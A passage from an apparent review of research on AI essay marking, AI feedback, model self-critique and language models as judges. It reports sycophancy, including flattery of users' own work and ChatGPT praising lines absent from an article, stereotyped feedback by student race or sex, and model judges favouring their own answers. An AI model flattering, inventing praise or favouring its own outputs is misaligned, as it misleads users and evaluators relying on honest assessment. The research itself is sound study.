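| 138 Nottingham assignments | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.41 |
| 364 Manchester Metropolitan assignments | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.33 |

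Human markers of the American essays agreed with each other at 0.745, so Claude Fable 5.1 may already agree with them as closely as they agree with one another. But 50 essays are too few to be sure, and the model's true agreement with them could plausibly be anywhere from 0.59 to 0.85.

A university can't assume that a model that worked well elsewhere will work on its own students' essays. GPT-5.4, the best single model at Cambridge, had the lowest QWK of the three models tested at Manchester Metropolitan. Manchester Metropolitan gave more very high and very low marks, which models handle badly, but this explains only about an eighth of the difference in average error between the two universities. Even on assignments with similar marks, the models were less accurate at Manchester Metropolitan than at Cambridge.

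Agreement between human markers is a modest standard here too. Corsi and colleagues cite a 1997 study in which the correlation between two markers' marks on compulsory British psychology courses ranged from 0.47 to 0.93. GPT-5.4's marks at Cambridge had a rank correlation of 0.67 with human marks, well within that range. The correlations for the best models at the other two universities were just below the range.

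### Why good essays lose marks and weak ones gain them

Model B's problem is common. In Rangel and Davalos's study, 97% of the open-weight models' marks were 2, 3 or 4. The models gave an average of 4.00 to essays that human markers had given a 6, and 2.15 to those given a 1. Corsi and colleagues found that when the human marks for two assignments differed by 10 points, the models' marks differed by only 2.5 to 3. The three models' combined marks were 11.6 points too high for work below 50 and 11.9 too low for first-class work (70 and above).

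Some of this would happen with any second marker. Essays with very high marks got them partly because the marker was generous, so another person would tend to mark them lower. But a second person's marks would normally be about as spread out as the first person's, and the standard deviation of the models' marks was only 46% to 83% of that of the human marks. Corsi and colleagues also chose the instructions that gave the smallest errors, which may have favored marks near the middle.

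Telling the models to avoid a narrow range of marks didn't help any of them, and it made Claude less accurate. Stretching the marks afterwards also enlarges each model's individual mistakes. For Claude, adding 3.9 points to every mark cut the average error from 7.4 points to 6.7. Stretching the marks to match the human spread gave the highest QWK but raised the average error to 7.6.

Averaging several models doesn't solve the problem either, because all three university models erred in the same direction on 63% of assignments, compared with the 19% expected if their errors were independent. Giving a model something to compare the essay with may help more. *MADRAG* (2026) describes a system that looks up relevant material and has several models debate the mark. On the most extreme scores, the paper reports that this system was off by about one point, compared with more than 1.5 for a single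 model. Debate without the lookup helped much less.

A school can also use some of its own marked essays to correct the model's marks. Rangel and Davalos used 100 human-marked essays to predict marks from word count alone and reached a QWK of 0.69, higher than any open-weight model without the help of marked essays. Combining word count with the three best models' marks raised the QWK to 0.76, about the level of agreement between human markers.

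This result reflects the human marks as much as the models. People gave longer essays much higher marks, and the models' marks followed length less closely. Better writers may have more to say, or markers may reward length for its own sake. If markers do, a model that ignores length could be fairer and still get a lower QWK. Rangel and Davalos therefore advise against using length to decide marks that matter.

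### Comments from teachers and models

In *AI as a Teaching Partner* (2025), a study in secondary schools, teachers often found a system's scores inconsistent with their own marking criteria but still valued its written comments. In a survey, 57% called the feedback clear and usable, 24% called it vague or unhelpful, and 18% called it incorrect or misleading. These are shares of teachers, so the share of comments that were wrong could be quite different.

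The share of AI comments judged acceptable depends on who judges them. In one study summarized in *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (Chen, Haldar and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4 commented on 103 project proposals by postgraduate students, and a human assessor approved 90% of its comments on matters the instructor had not mentioned. In a study cited in *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (Lu, Ju and colleagues, 2026), students who didn't know the source of each comment rejected more than 40% of the AI's comments on their academic writing, compared with less than 20% of their instructors'. Like developers, students may reject valid comments.

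Another study that Chen and colleagues summarize compared GPT-3.5 with 16 teachers on 200 school essays. Most of the teachers had more than 15 years' experience, and all had three hours of training in giving feedback. The teachers' comments were more accurate, gave clearer directions, focused more on what mattered and had a more supportive tone. GPT-3.5 was better only at tying its comments to the marking criteria. The differences were modest, even though the model is now very old and few students get feedback from teachers with this much preparation.

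Kaliisa, Misiejuk and colleagues (2025) combined 41 studies in *How does artificial intelligence compare to human feedback?* and found no significant difference between AI and human feedback. Such averages deserve some suspicion, because *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning* examined 1,840 results from 67 reviews of AI in education and found signs of severe publication bias, meaning that studies with favorable results were more likely to be published.

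The quality of human feedback also varies from course to course. In *A Comparative Study of Technical Writing Feedback Quality* (2026), students on a writing course rated their instructor's comments the clearest and most specific, but students on an operating systems course complained that the human feedback was inconsistent. In *Understanding Teacher Revisions of Large Language Model-Generated Feedback*, Borchers, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026) found that 117 teachers left about 80% of AI comments unchanged, which suggests they were fairly content with them, though some may have been short of time.

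Feedback on fiction depends the most on taste. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a model on people's judgments of story feedback. Raters gave 2.8% of the model's feedback the lowest of five scores and 4.7% the second lowest, so really bad advice was rare. But the paper points out that the most important problem in a story depends on what its author is trying to do. A suggestion to explain a character's motives may appeal to a rater and still be wrong for an author who left them unclear on purpose. Grammarly's Expert Review put famous names on such suggestions, but they are still a matter of taste.

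### Do students' revisions improve?

Lu and colleagues ran a trial with 354 students and 11 teaching assistants in an introductory economics course. An AI drafted a comment for each item in the marking criteria, which the teaching assistants could use, edit or ignore. For example, one student was supposed to analyze how a shift toward oat milk affects almond milk, but discussed only oat milk. The AI suggested asking how the two products are related in consumers' choices. Each student got AI-assisted comments on one of two assignments and comments from a teaching assistant working without the AI on the other.

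Students' revisions were 0.50 standard deviations better (Cohen's d) after the AI-assisted comments, enough to move an average student to about the 70th percentile. The improvement was larger when the teaching assistants used more of the AI's suggested criticisms. But an AI evaluator scored the revisions, and it may have favored changes that another AI had prompted. The students also did no better on a later test of learning. The result supports giving teaching assistants an AI to work with, but it provides little evidence about whether AI could replace them.

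Chen and colleagues describe a trial with 459 tenth-grade students learning English, half of whom got comments from GPT-3.5 alone while the others were told to revise without comments. The comments improved the revisions by 0.19 standard deviations but made no significant difference to the next essay the students wrote. Students who got comments gave usefulness ratings 1.19 standard deviations higher than the other group's, a much larger difference than the improvement in their revisions.

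In another trial, 269 trainee teachers read either GPT-4's comments on their own answer or an expert's explanation that was the same for everyone. On a new case, the GPT-4 group justified its decisions slightly better but did not make better decisions.

*Generative AI offers more, but students revise less* (2026) compared AI feedback with teachers' feedback on argumentative essays by 70 graduate students. Raters preferred the AI's feedback when it was instructed to reason step by step, but the essays did not improve significantly more. With 70 students in three groups, the trial could easily have missed a moderate difference. The quality of the AI's feedback also varied with the quality of the first draft, unlike that of the teachers' feedback.

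### Flattery

Students may rate comments highly because the comments are flattering. Researchers call a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear *sycophancy*. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma and colleagues asked AI assistants for feedback on arguments, poems and mathematical solutions. They added remarks to some requests, such as that the user liked or had written the text, but left the text unchanged. According to *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026), the assistants were reliably more positive about work in which the user had a stake.

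In a more extreme case from the same paper, the writer Amanda Guinzburg gave ChatGPT a link to one of her articles and asked for its opinion. ChatGPT called it "a stunning piece" and praised a line about Madonna and a description of Instagram, neither of which was in the article. Such praise is worthless as a judgment of quality, though the false quotations made the error easy for Guinzburg to catch.

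Sycophancy persists, but instructions can reduce it. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) scored how positive models' feedback was on poems, arguments and mathematics. The average scores ranged from 21 to 35 when the instructions warned against sycophancy, and from 42 to 55 otherwise. A lower score doesn't prove that the feedback was fairer, because a model told not to flatter may find fault even with a good poem. The scores also don't show how much of the praise depends on the user claiming to be the author.

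A company can also make its writing tool more flattering through instructions that users normally don't see. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) tested assistants with different personalities on tasks that included feedback on email drafts, and told one to avoid "direct disagreement, skepticism or criticism". A writer who wants a blunt opinion can ask for the text's main weaknesses without saying who wrote it, but this doesn't guarantee an honest answer.

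### The race, sex and first language of the writer

In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) asked four models to comment on 600 essays by eighth-grade students. They kept each essay the same and added a sentence about the student, such as "The student is Black" or "The student is female". The models are now old, and GPT-4o was one of the newest.

The comments changed in stereotyped ways depending on how the student was described. GPT-4o told a student described as Asian to capitalize "I" in order "to show self-respect and attention to detail". Students described as Black got more praise and more suggestions to write about their own experience, while those described as White got more advice about evidence and argument. For students described as English learners, the comments concentrated on grammar and spelling.

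Tan and colleagues identified the 20 words that most distinguished the comments for each group. For students described as Black, these included "powerful", "systemic" and "stereotype". After excluding very common words and words about the essay topic, these 20 words made up 1.0% of the remaining words in the comments when the instructions didn't describe the student, 1.4% when they described the student as White and 2.9% when they described the student as Black. Some increase was certain, because Tan and colleagues had chosen the words for being more common in comments for Black students. Suggesting a student's race through a name had smaller and less consistent effects than stating it.

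The instructions asked for comments that met the student's needs, which may have led the models to use whatever they were told about the student. A teacher might reasonably want simpler wording for a student who is learning English, but the essay's argument still needs the same improvements. The models gave less advice about the argument when they were told about the student's language.

Du, Borchers and Cukurova (2025), in *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics*, tested six models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on another 600 school essays. In one experiment, they told the models whether the writer was male or female, and only the GPT and Llama models responded differently depending on the stated gender. In another, they swapped gendered words inside the essays, such as "he" for "she". Changing male words to female ones altered the feedback more than the reverse in all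 six models.

Swapping these words can change an essay's meaning slightly, so some difference in the feedback would be reasonable. The measurements show how much the feedback's wording changed, not whether the advice got worse. Du and colleagues read the comments and found that feedback for male writers more often left choices to the writer, while feedback for female writers was more controlling.

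A model can also treat groups differently when nobody tells it who the writer is. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (Gayed, 2026) examined this with 12,100 essays from the TOEFL English test by speakers of 11 languages. The model was a version of Gemma 3 trained to mark essays. Human markers had put each essay in a low, medium or high band. Within every band, the model gave speakers of German, French, Italian and Spanish marks 0.21 to 0.33 points higher on a five-point scale than speakers of Japanese, Korean and Chinese. It moved 52% of the European group's low-band essays into a higher band, compared with 34% of the East Asian group's.

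The model's training essays don't explain the gap, because they included almost equal numbers by Korean and Spanish speakers, yet the model marked Korean speakers low for their band and Spanish speakers high. Gayed suggests that the model may be reacting to habits of style that shouldn't affect the mark, or that the European essays may really be better within each band. The second explanation is plausible because the bands are wide. Human markers put 61% of the German speakers' essays in the high band but only 17% of the Japanese speakers', so within any band, the German speakers' essays may also tend to be nearer the top. Testing this would require the markers' original scores, which the public collection of essays leaves out.

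## Models criticising their own work

A model can also review its own draft and then rewrite it. Users ask for this when they tell a chatbot to check its answer, and some systems do it automatically, as the AAAI-26 system did with its draft reviews. Self-critique works best when an answer is hard to find but easy to check, or when developers have trained the model to check its work. On many other tasks it raises scores by a few percentage points or not at all, and it sometimes makes a good answer worse.

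### Draft, critique, revise, stop

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) describes a simple loop in which one model does every step. The model writes a draft, gives feedback on it when prompted, and then uses that feedback to rewrite it. For each revision, the prompt also includes the earlier drafts and feedback, to help the model avoid repeating mistakes. In one example, a program added up the numbers from 1 to N one at a time. The model criticised this as slow and suggested the formula N(N+1)/2, which it used in the revision.

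The loop ends after a set number of rounds, or when the feedback contains no further corrections. A model that decides for itself when to stop often does so at once. *ATLAS* (2026) reports that on most questions the model accepted its first draft. *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models* (2026) proposes running another round only if the expected improvement is worth more than the cost of the computation. On coding tasks with three leading models, this rule gave better value for money than the best existing method.

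In some self-correction methods, the model only rereads its own work. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) calls this intrinsic self-correction. Other methods add outside evidence, such as test results, a web search or a second model's opinion. A failed test can give the model new information, while rereading can only help it make better use of the information it already has. A second model may help less than a test, because models miss many of the same errors.

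Whether a loop raises accuracy depends on three numbers. Suppose a share *a* of the first answers is right, and the critique spoils a share *b* of the right answers and repairs a share *c* of the wrong ones. Then

new accuracy = a(1 − b) + (1 − a)c.

If a model gets 80 of 100 questions right, and critiquing its own answers spoils 10% of the right ones and repairs 30% of the wrong ones, it loses 8 right answers and gains 6. Its accuracy falls from 80% to 78%. This happens even though the critique is three times as likely to repair a wrong answer as to spoil a right one, because the model started with four times as many right answers as wrong ones.

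If a model's answers have accuracy a, and revising them after self-critique spoils a right answer with probability b and repairs a wrong one with probability c, revision raises accuracy only when a is below c / (b + c). With b = 0.10 and c = 0.30, that threshold is 0.75, so a model with an accuracy of 0.60 would improve to 0.66. A model that is right 95% of the time has 19 right answers for every wrong one, so it improves only if its critique is more than 19 times as likely to repair a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. Extra rounds don't solve the problem, because if b and c stay the same, each round moves accuracy closer to the threshold, wherever it started.

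### How the answer key inflated early results

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) describes OpenAI models trained to summarize texts and criticize the summaries. When a summary contained a deliberately hidden flaw, readers found it 45% of the time with a model's help and 27% of the time without it. But the models seemed to recognize more flaws than they could explain. The researchers compared each model's yes-or-no judgments of whether answers were flawed with its written criticisms, and found no clear sign that this gap narrowed as models grew.

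*Self-Refine* reported large gains a year later, mostly on tasks where quality is a matter of taste. Judges preferred GPT-4's revised replies in a conversation 74.6% of the time and the originals 25.4%. The paper counts the 49-point difference as the gain, although judges would have chosen each version half the time if the revisions had been no better. GPT-4's success rate at speeding up programs rose from 27.3% to 36.0%, but its score on school mathematics barely changed, from 92.9% to 93.1%. For 94% of the mathematics problems, ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good".

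Other early studies had reported clear gains on reasoning tasks. Huang and colleagues found that these studies had used the correct answers to decide when to stop, so the model only ever revised answers that were wrong. The table shows what happened when they repeated the tests with and without the answer key, allowing up to two rounds of correction:

| Model and test | First answer | Corrected with the key | Corrected without it |
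|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, common-sense questions | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, common-sense questions | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

In the formula, the key sets b to 0, so accuracy can't fall. The key also shows which answers are wrong, which leaves four of the five options on each common-sense question that the model missed. Two random guesses among those four, without repeats, would include the right answer half the time. Random guessing would therefore have raised GPT-3.5's score from 75.8% to 87.9%, almost all of the gain that the model achieved with the key.

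Without the answer key, GPT-3.5 often abandoned a correct answer for another plausible option. Asking a model to review its answer can itself suggest that something is wrong with it. The wording of the request affected the results, but none of the three review prompts that Huang and colleagues tried on GPT-4 Turbo improved on its first answers.

Huang and colleagues also found that a poor first prompt can make self-critique look better than it is. One task in *Self-Refine* was to write text using a long list of given concepts, and revision raised ChatGPT's score from 44% to 67%. But the feedback prompt explained the requirement more clearly than the original request did. When they put the full requirement in the original request, the first draft scored 81.8% and revision lowered the score to 75.1%.

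### Why a model misses its own mistakes

One possible reason a model can correct its own wrong answer is that checking an answer can be much easier than producing one. In a satisfiability (SAT) problem, the model must set each variable to true or false so that every clause of a formula holds. Nine variables allow 512 combinations, and finding one that works may take many attempts. Checking a proposed answer only requires reading the clauses one by one. The clause "a or b or not c", for example, fails only if a and b are false and c is true. A criticism that identifies the failing clause is easy to verify and shows the model where to start revising.

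For many questions, a model can check its answer only by solving the problem again. Suppose a problem says that Ann has three fewer apples than Bob, and the model reads this as three more. When it reviews its solution, it may misread the sentence again, find that the arithmetic fits that reading, and approve the answer. Missing knowledge causes a similar problem. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of methods that use written feedback, points out that a model's own feedback can't identify information the model doesn't have.

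Weak models can be very poor at judging their own work. In *Sample More, Reflect Less*, Mirzaei (2026) asked a small Qwen model whether its answers to 300 mathematics problems were correct, and it answered yes every time. Its answers were wrong for 26% of the easier problems and 54% of the harder ones.

Models are also less likely to correct a mistake when it appears to be their own. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) put the same errors either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply. Tsui calls the relative drop in the correction rate between the two a blind spot, so a model that corrects 80% of the errors in the user's message but 28% of those in its own reply would have a blind spot of 65% (1 − 28/80). The average across 14 open-weight models was 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models could often correct the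 errors but didn't. Tsui attributes the blind spot to ordinary training examples, which rarely show someone noticing and fixing their own error.

These 14 models were not *reasoning models*, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, and the errors were planted. When Tsui presented models' real, uncorrected errors as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Pasting an AI's answer into a new conversation as someone else's work may therefore help a little, but most of the errors will probably remain. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) found that models also rated the same action as more correct when it appeared to be their own. This resembles self-preference, the tendency of model judges to favor their own text.

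### Which tasks improve

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested five models without any outside feedback. They report how many answers changed from right to wrong and from wrong to right, which makes it possible to work out b and c:

| Model and task | First answers right (a) | Right answers spoiled (b) | Wrong answers repaired (c) | Right after revision |
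|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, SAT | 75.6% | 0% | 74% | 93.6% |
| Mistral Large, SAT | 34.6% | 6% | 50% | 65.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1, open-ended reasoning puzzles | 35.3% | 7% | 22% | 47.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, expert-level exam questions | 34.2% | 27% | 16% | 35.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, multiple-choice reasoning puzzles | 35.0% | 38% | 20% | 34.5% |

The gain was largest on SAT because the models rarely replaced a correct solution with a wrong one. On the exam questions, Gemini was more likely to change a right answer to a wrong one than to correct a wrong answer. Its accuracy still rose slightly because about two thirds of its first answers were wrong.

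Models tended to gain more from reviewing their own work on kinds of reasoning puzzle whose answers were easier to check, although other models judged how easy they were to check. The gains were negligible or negative on tasks such as recommending a film. In a word game with many reasonable moves, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored worse overall when it reviewed its clues. It replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns, so it was hardly using the review to tell good clues from bad.

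Longer written answers are harder to improve. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on 1,000 problems, including humanities essays and questions from the California bar exam. Each problem had a checklist of about ten criteria, and an answer passed only if GPT-4.1 judged that it met them all. When models revised their answers over five rounds without feedback, the change in their pass rates ranged from a fall of 2.5 percentage points to a rise of 2.6. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the highest pass rate, went from 29.5% to 31.3%.

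When Lee and colleagues gave Gemini the checklist but no advice on how to meet it, its pass rate reached 75.8%. With feedback on the criteria its previous answer had failed, it reached 94.7%. They conclude that models can often fix a problem but can't identify what needs fixing. This is probably right, but the figures exaggerate the point because many of the checklists came from reference answers and could give away part of the solution. An author who asks a model for a revision can still use this result by naming the criteria, such as the question the essay must answer or the objections it must address.

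Law was an exception, with Claude Opus 4.1 gaining 7.8 points without help and Gemini 2.5 Pro gaining 5.0. In science and mathematics, the leading reasoning models' scores changed by −1.2 to +2.5 points. A bar exam answer has to cover many separate issues, so a second reading may reveal one the draft missed.

Revision can also make a text read better without making it more accurate. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes a study of literary translation with nine models and seven language pairs. Revision mainly improved fluency, style and terminology, while gains in faithfulness to the original were smaller and less consistent. The revised translations moved toward the model's own way of writing instead of correcting the draft's errors. A reader who judged the revisions only by their polish could easily overestimate how much the translations had improved.

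### Training a model to check itself

Reasoning models often go back over an answer before they give it. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined this checking in the written working of eight models on mathematics problems. Over 90% of the checks that came after a first answer merely confirmed it, and in most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The checking took up 17% to 48% of the text and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. These figures leave out mistakes that the models caught before reaching a first answer, so they probably understate how much the models correct themselves.

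Reasoning models may still gain more than other models from a separate round of critique. *BiVerify* (2026) applied the *Self-Refine* loop to two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on competition mathematics. The ordinary version solved 36.5% of the problems both before and after, while the reasoning version rose from 37.6% to 41.2%. That gain is six problems out of 170, so it could be partly luck.

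A model rewarded only for correct final answers can reach them by faulty reasoning and never learn to notice the fault. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) addressed this by training a model to judge proofs as well as write them. Mathematicians scored a set of proofs as 1 if complete, 0.5 if they had minor errors and 0 if they had a fatal flaw, and a verifier model learned to predict the scores.

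A verifier could give a bad proof the right score but list errors that did not exist. The researchers therefore trained another model to check whether the reported errors existed and justified the score. When they added this check to the verifier's training, the checking model's average quality rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores remained just as accurate.

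Shao and colleagues then trained the proof-writing model to judge its own proofs by the same standard. Before this training, it tended to rate its proofs correct even when the verifier could easily find flaws. The new reward was based 76% on the proof and 24% on the accuracy of the model's self-assessment. A proof that deserved 0 earned a reward of 0 if the model rated it perfect, but 0.24 if the model reported the flaw and described it correctly. A correct proof with an accurate assessment earned 1. The model therefore got the highest reward by fixing the flaws it found, but reporting those it couldn't fix also increased its reward.

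On harder problems, the model's proofs improved when the researchers allowed more rounds of self-critique, up to eight attempts in all. The model could also identify its better proofs. The system's own verifier measured these improvements, but human experts graded the competition results. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university competition where the best human score was 90.

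These results took a lot of checking. For each problem, the system began with 64 proofs and wrote 64 analyses of each, or 4,096 reviews before the first revision. It then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if one passed all 64 checks. Asking a chatbot to look over its answer once is unlikely to produce similar results.

Learning to check can also make a model better at solving problems. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained small Qwen models either to solve mathematics problems or only to judge their own solutions. The largest model scored 38.9% at solving problems after training on solving and 38.4% after training on judging, but the version trained on judging used about a quarter as much text. Training on solving did much less for judging. In the middle-sized model, it lowered accuracy at judging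 another model's solutions from 59.8% to 55.2%, while training on judging raised it to 65.7%. Developers therefore can't assume that a model that has become better at solving problems has also become better at judging solutions.

### The critique or the extra computation

A loop with three rounds calls the model seven times, and seven attempts at a problem would often beat one even without criticism. *Self-Refine* partly tests this by also having models rewrite their work without feedback. On inventing acronyms, GPT-3.5 scored 41.6% with its first draft, 48.0% after rewriting without feedback and 56.4% with specific feedback, so a little under half of the gain came from rewriting alone. ChatGPT gained less on speeding up programs, and most of that gain came from the feedback.

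Mirzaei made a stricter comparison by testing self-critique against majority voting, which asks the same question several times and keeps the most common answer. Voting was given as much generated text as each method it was compared with. The tests used small Qwen models on two sets of 150 mathematics problems, and no method reliably beat voting. With the largest model, *Self-Refine* scored 66.7% on the harder set, compared with 73.0% for voting with the same amount of text. In five of the six combinations of model and problem set, *Self-Refine* was exactly as accurate as a single attempt, although it used about five to six times as much text.

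In another test, Mirzaei had each model produce eight answers and choose the best. On the harder set, the middle-sized model's choices were right 52.0% of the time, while the most common of the same eight answers was right 69.3% of the time. The model had produced enough correct answers but was bad at picking them out. For the largest model, the gap was 1.3 points, which could be due to chance. Even that model has only about 7 billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading models, which may choose as well as this kind of vote does, or better.

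Some studies have found that critique helps models improve their answers. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) found that revision worked better with a written critique than without one in most settings. One 7-billion-parameter model improved from 44.9% to 47.2% on a set of olympiad problems. In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5 each solved five of the six olympiad problems with a loop of checking and revising. The models scored between 21.4% and 38.1% with another method that also used extra computation to improve their answers. That method may have used less computation than the loop, which may explain part of the difference.

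Voting also requires answers that can match, as when seven of ten attempts at an arithmetic problem produce the same number. Ten drafts of an essay will all be different, so the closest equivalent for essays and proofs is to write several drafts and choose the best, which again requires someone to judge them. When Saunders and colleagues tried this with summaries, revising eight times without a critique and keeping the version that the model rated highest worked at least as well as revising in response to a critique, and possibly better.

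## Models as judges of quality

Developers often use another language model to choose the best of several drafts. Researchers also use model judges when they have more answers or reviews than people could read, as King and Worthington did when they used GPT-5.5 to compare their AI and human reviews. Model judges agree with people fairly often, but the order, length and style of the answers can change their verdicts. The judges also tend to favor their own answers, and they often miss mistakes in work they couldn't have done themselves.

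### Scores, choices and checklists

Using a language model to judge quality is usually called "LLM-as-a-judge", a name that comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* by Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023). They wrote 80 questions for chatbots and compared GPT-4's judgments of the answers with those of 58 experts. GPT-4 agreed with the experts more than 80% of the time, according to *InspectorRAGet* (2024), which reanalyzes the data.

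A judge sees the question, one or more answers, and instructions about what makes an answer good. Sometimes it also sees a correct answer to compare them with. It can give its verdict in three forms:

- With a score, the judge rates each answer, for example from 0 to 5 for accuracy and again for completeness. Software then averages the ratings.
- With a choice, the judge picks the better of two answers, and the share of comparisons that a model wins is its win rate. Ranking eight answers amounts to making 28 choices.
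- With a checklist, the judge answers yes or no to each item. The result is either the share of items met or a pass for meeting all of them.

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, so these probabilities can also show how strongly a judge favors one answer. Suppose a judge comparing two summaries gives "1" a probability of 0.60 and "2" a probability of 0.20. Counting only those two words, summary 1 scores 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75. *LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own generations*, by Panickssery and colleagues (2024), repeats each comparison with the summaries swapped and averages the results. If the same summary scores 0.45 when it comes second, its average is 0.60.

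Scores are harder to compare across judges than rankings are, because some judges are stricter than others. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answered 620 questions from practicing American doctors. Each model then scored and ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing which model had written them. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower, on a scale from 0 to 5, than the other judges did, but it ranked them above 93.7% of the competing answers. It was probably a strict marker, though someone who looked only at the scores would have concluded that it was biased against itself.

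### Order of presentation

Zheng and colleagues tested for order bias by having GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, which produced pairs of similar answers. Each judge model then compared every pair in both orders. An unbiased judge would pick the same answer either way, but all the judges showed a strong bias, and most favored the answer that came first.

The order in which answers are presented still affects newer models' choices. Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, lists an April test of 27 models in which even the best, Xiaomi's MiMo V2 Pro, changed its choice 19.8% of the time when the order changed. The rate depends on how close the answers are in quality, since order should matter less when one is clearly better.

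The usual remedy for position bias is to run each comparison in both orders and count a win only if the judge picks the same answer each time. Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs of answers from models A and B. In 80 pairs its choice doesn't depend on the order, and each model wins 40. In the other 20 it picks whichever answer comes first. If A's answer always comes first, A appears to win by 60 to 40. Running both orders gives 40 wins each and 20 ties.

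Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, consider position bias relatively easy to fix. Trying every order is impractical for longer lists, because eight answers can appear in 40,320 orders. Ansari and colleagues instead shuffled the answers for every judgment, measured how much each position helped, and subtracted that amount from the ranks, which didn't change their main result.

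### Length and style

Reversing the order of the answers doesn't help if the judge picks the longer one both times. To test for this, researchers lengthen an answer without adding information. Zheng and colleagues repeated the contents of numbered lists in 23 answers. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) tested models that can judge images as well as text on longer versions with the same meaning, and found them more vulnerable to length than to order.

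Researchers at Microsoft and Yonsei University changed five features of how answers were presented and found that model judges reversed their choices 28.6% of the time on average (reported in EconoTimes, *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites*, 2026). GPT-4o, a 2024 model, reversed its choice in 39.4% of cases when an answer was turned into a comprehensive list and in 36.6% when its length changed. Some reversals could be reasonable, because a list can make an answer easier to use.

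Ansari and colleagues, who used much newer models, found that doubling an answer's length was associated with a rise of 1.31 places in the ranking and 0.59 points in the score. Longer answers may deserve part of this rise, since they can cover more and completeness was one of the scoring criteria. But Ansari and colleagues cite an experiment by Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues in which long medical answers still scored high when paired with unrelated questions.

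*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends adjusting scores to correct for length bias. Suppose one answer scores 4.2 and another, half as long, scores 3.9. Subtracting 0.59 from the longer answer's score lowers it to 3.61, so the shorter answer ranks higher. This is unfair if the extra length was useful. The adjustment also has to suit the judge, because *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that length bias differs between families of models.

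Comparing a model's judgments with people's may not reveal a bias toward longer answers, because people can have the same bias. InspectorRAGet found that in the data from Zheng and colleagues, both GPT-4 and the human experts chose longer answers more often than shorter ones.

Tone can mislead a judge too. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* warns that judges reward confident answers even when they are wrong, and suggests giving the judge explicit criteria. This may not help much, since when Ansari and colleagues removed their criteria and asked only about overall quality, the judges' preferences between two answers stayed the same 91.5% of the time. Another remedy is to rewrite all the answers in one style before comparing them, as King and Worthington did with their reviews.

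### Self-preference

A simple way to look for self-preference is to count how often a judge picks its own answer. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of the competing ones. But the other judges also thought highly of them, so many of those choices may have been fair. Ansari and colleagues therefore compared two rankings of the same answer:

self-preference = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the model that wrote it

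If a model ranks its own answer second and the other judges rank that answer fourth on average, the model's self-preference is two places. This measure controls for the answer's quality because all the judges rank the same text.

| Judge | Self-preference, in places | Own answer ranked above a competitor's | Average rank from all eight judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.94 | 89.5% | 4.30 |
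| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.22 | 93.7% | 3.37 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1.24 | 73.7% | 3.92 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.97 | 99.4% | 1.89 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 0.73 | 30.2% | 6.52 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.68 | 56.8% | 4.62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.65 | 59.8% | 4.39 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.32 | 18.8% | 6.99 |

All eight judges favored their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. This includes the Qwen models, although they seldom ranked their own answers near the top.

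The table doesn't show that Opus is a fairer judge than the GPT models. The other judges already ranked Opus's answers about second, so Opus could raise them by only one place, and it nearly always did. The average of 1.22 is also slightly inflated, because a judge that moves its own answer up pushes the other seven down. If all the judges raised their own answers equally, the corrected average would be about 1.07 places.

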